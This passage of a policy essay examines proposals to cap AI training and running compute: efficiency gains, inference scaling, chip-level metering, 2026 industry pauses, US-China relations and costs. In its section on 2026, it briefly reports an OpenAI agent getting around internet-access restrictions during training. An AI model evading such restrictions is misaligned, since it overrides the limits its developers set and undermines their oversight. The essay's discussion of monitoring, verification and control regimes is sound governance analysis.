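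They also explain why training compute is a crude measure of potential harm. Compute correlates with how well a model fits its data, which correlates with what the model can do, which correlates with how much harm it might cause. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to harm, the correlation between compute and harm would be only about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to act as a first filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says explicitly that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A cap would define those conditions, so Aguirre is relying on compute for more than some of its strongest defenders think it can do.

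*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the thresholds of the time shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models were overtaking large ones; Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. This comparison slightly overstates the problem because compute thresholds count operations, not parameters. Llama-3's developers trained it on far more text, so by the usual rule of thumb Falcon took only about five times as much computation, not 22 times, but it still performed worse.

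Supporters of a cap reply that a better measure is useless if nobody can verify it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI, calls compute an indirect but pragmatic proxy. It rejects tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because they cannot detect failures nobody has thought of. This is a fair argument for a low cap, but it does not address generality.

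Compute is an imprecise basis for limiting breadth, because a threshold can restrict harmless work and still miss systems regulators may want to limit. Wang and colleagues give climate modelling as an example of the harmless work. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general models, so a cap high enough to permit a chatbot would not cover them. It would also permit a small chatbot that is mediocre at everything. Restricting harmless work is the easier problem to fix, since a law could exempt large models that are plainly narrow, as the European and Californian definitions already do. A regulator would then have to judge breadth only for models above the cap.

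### How fast a cap wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This means efficiency grew nearly threefold a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Aguirre cites a rate of 2.5 times a year for image recognition and concedes that, at such a rate, a cap "would not be a useful one for very long".

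The table applies three rates to his training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. The sixfold rate is slightly above Epoch's range, but it would be rash to rule it out because AI now does a growing share of AI research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁷ FLOP buys after three years, in today's FLOP | Where the cap would have to be by then to have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
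| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |

At the highest rate, a cap that started at fifty times GPT-4's total would have to fall to less than a quarter of that total within three years.

Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every 2.1 years. At their prices, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $700 million. If efficiency tripled each year and chip prices kept falling at that rate, training an equally good model would cost about $10 million after three years. That drop would raise the number of organisations able to break the rule, perhaps from a dozen to thousands.

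A cap on training computation would still slow progress, even if efficiency gains partly offset it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If training runs kept growing at that rate and efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years a developer without a cap would have nearly a thousand times as much effective computation, and a developer already at the cap would have 27 times as much. On the logarithmic scale researchers usually use to plot these trends, the cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress more than that, because laboratories discover some efficiencies by running huge experiments, which the cap could prevent.

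Regulators could keep lowering the cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends that they be able to do so quickly, as the European Commission can with its own threshold. But a lower cap would outlaw older models that exceed it only because their developers used inefficient methods, so it would have to exempt them or apply only to new models. It would also cover many more companies. Heim and Koessler note that greater efficiency is a reason both to lower a threshold, because weaker hardware can now produce the same danger, and to raise it, because the rule starts to burden universities and start-ups.

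The number of models near these thresholds is already growing fast. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP. The count is partly guesswork, because Epoch AI searched for models from lesser-known laboratories by looking for test scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to be over the threshold. This method becomes less reliable as smaller models reach the same scores. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 103 to 306 for the lower threshold. An agency could inspect 81 models, but policing everyone who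 might secretly train another would be a separate task.

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that is adjusted each year to catch a certain percentage of new models, and would combine it with other measures in an index of risk. This is a sensible way to decide whom to inspect, but it would not work as a ceiling, because the permitted level would rise whenever the industry's did.

### Moving computation from training to use

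A developer can also leave training alone and spend more computation on each answer, for example by having the model write many drafts. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb:

effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in computation per answer)^0.7.

A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So a model could be far below every legal threshold and still perform like one near Aguirre's cap.

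Aguirre's cap on running speed, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, would hardly affect this case. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and normally writes 1,000 tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, an ordinary answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one that uses 10,000 times as much computation takes 2 × 10¹⁸. A system running at the speed cap could do that in a fiftieth of a second.

Heim and Koessler had expected improvements after the main training run to be incremental, and unlikely to let a model skip several generations. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, four months after their paper. Ord notes that many techniques reached a plateau beyond which more computation per answer did not help, and that getting past it took a lot of research. But the plateaus were already shifting to higher levels of computation, and OpenAI had shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much as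 its smallest reasoning model.

Ord argues that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that also counted computation per answer would regulate how people use them. The same model would be legal for a question that needs little computation and illegal for one that needs a lot. As a compromise, he suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this is more complicated and leaves fewer clear boundaries.

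If an impressive answer takes a great deal of computation, limits are somewhat easier to enforce, because someone who steals the model still has to pay for the chips to run it, and the company that owns the chips can see the traffic. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor or control AI in use and finds that the basic technology for fifteen is already in commercial products, but that none of the twenty is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the conclusion about states is hard to doubt, because a government that owns the data centre can switch off the monitor.

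### Who would do the counting

At present, regulators mostly have to believe what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Outsiders cannot easily calculate training compute themselves, because they need the number of parameters and the amount of data, and companies increasingly withhold both, according to the AI Index.

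Supporters answer that hardware is much easier to control than software. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and one foundry in Taiwan, TSMC, makes nearly all of the chips. A government could therefore impose conditions through a handful of firms. Aguirre compares the chips to enriched uranium, with the advantage that controls can be built into a chip. Each chip could hold a secret key for signing messages, and its permission to run could expire unless a regulator renewed it. The regulator could also check a chip's location by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a query within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres from where the query was sent.

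Aguirre says that today's chips have the features needed for a first version, but Ansari is less optimistic. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, but they are meant for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. They would therefore be adequate only if the company using the chips cooperated. A tamper-resistant meter would take up little room, since one design needs at most 400 million transistors on a chip that has 80 billion. But nobody has a working prototype, and Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips had a meter.

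The meters would take five and a half to eight years to arrive. If efficiency triples each year, the cap would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the earlier date, roughly an eighth of the compute used to train GPT-4, to have the effect that a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP has now.

Cruder methods are available sooner. Cloud companies keep billing records, and software has identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre, but they don't show whether it is running a language model or a weather simulation. Ansari thinks that, like nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors should aim to detect cheating rather than make it impossible, and this seems right. But a state caught after a training run already has the model, while a state caught enriching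 uranium is usually still some way from a bomb.

Decentralised training could weaken even this. Large runs have needed thousands of chips linked by very fast connections, which is why Aguirre would limit which chips may connect to which. If developers learn to train well over ordinary internet links, regulators will have no single building to find. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written weeks after o1 appeared, described compute thresholds as good enough for getting four big companies to talk to the government, but probably ineffective for any rule that imposed real costs.

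### What companies put up with in 2026

AI companies stopped work several times in 2026, but never because a model was too general. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to *Path to Astra*, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it suspended outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused all other training and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

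So companies can stop quickly, but these pauses were less of a burden than a permanent cap would be. Each company chose its own terms, could resume when it liked, and kept selling its existing models. Rivals also kept going. Anthropic released a new flagship model two days after the September incident at OpenAI.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), in February Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry and then governments to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had just delayed a model for safety reasons.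 Some leading companies seem willing to accept a limit that binds the whole industry, but hardly any seem willing to be bound alone.

### Washington and Beijing

A limit that binds everyone would need the United States and China, and neither was close to adopting one in the autumn of 2026. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. China regulates AI more readily, but its newest rules, in force since July, cover services that imitate human companionship, so they restrict a particular use of AI rather than how general a system can be.

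After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These steps fall far short of a joint cap, though arms control has often started with modest measures such as a telephone hotline.

Countries would be strongly tempted to cheat, because on the figures above, one that ignored the cap for three years would have about 36 times the effective computation of one that obeyed it. The US already restricts chip sales to China, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that a system for locking chips remotely was another way to hold it back, especially if an American company held the keys. Aguirre would have several parties share the keys so that none could act alone. He also concedes that major powers have rarely been stopped from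 building what they badly want. When they have held back, as with genetically engineered soldiers, they did so by choice.

Supporters of a limit may have little time to use chip controls. Ansari warns that control over chips depends on only a few companies making them, and that this concentration may not last much longer than the research needed to make use of it.

### The price of a limit

Aguirre says that companies could still innovate and profit under his limits. This is largely true for existing products, because a cap above today's models would take none of them off the market. OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year in September 2026, according to an unconfirmed Axios report, and most of that would continue. But investors would lose the growth they have already paid for. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other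 capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and they did not assume that models would stop improving.

A stricter limit that withdrew general models already in use would hurt small customers most. A bank can train its own fraud detector, but a firm with a thousand varied tasks a day cannot train a narrow model for each, as the earlier cost example showed. The limit would also disrupt medical and programming tools built on general models. Scientists would keep AlphaFold but lose the general models that now do research-level mathematics, which no narrow model is ready to replace.

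Nobody has a credible estimate of the total cost, but a rough calculation shows how much a limit would have to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe to justify it. Suppose the limit cost the world $1 trillion a year for ten years, or $10 trillion in total, and a catastrophe would wipe out thirty years of economic output, or $3,000 trillion at Aguirre's figure of $100 trillion a year. On money alone, the limit would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than a third of a percentage point.

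Someone who takes the danger seriously will find that a very low bar, but the calculation depends on how much the limit reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. A person could put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still oppose a limit that only moved the most dangerous work to a country without one. If that country were also more careless, the limit would cost $10 trillion and increase the risk.
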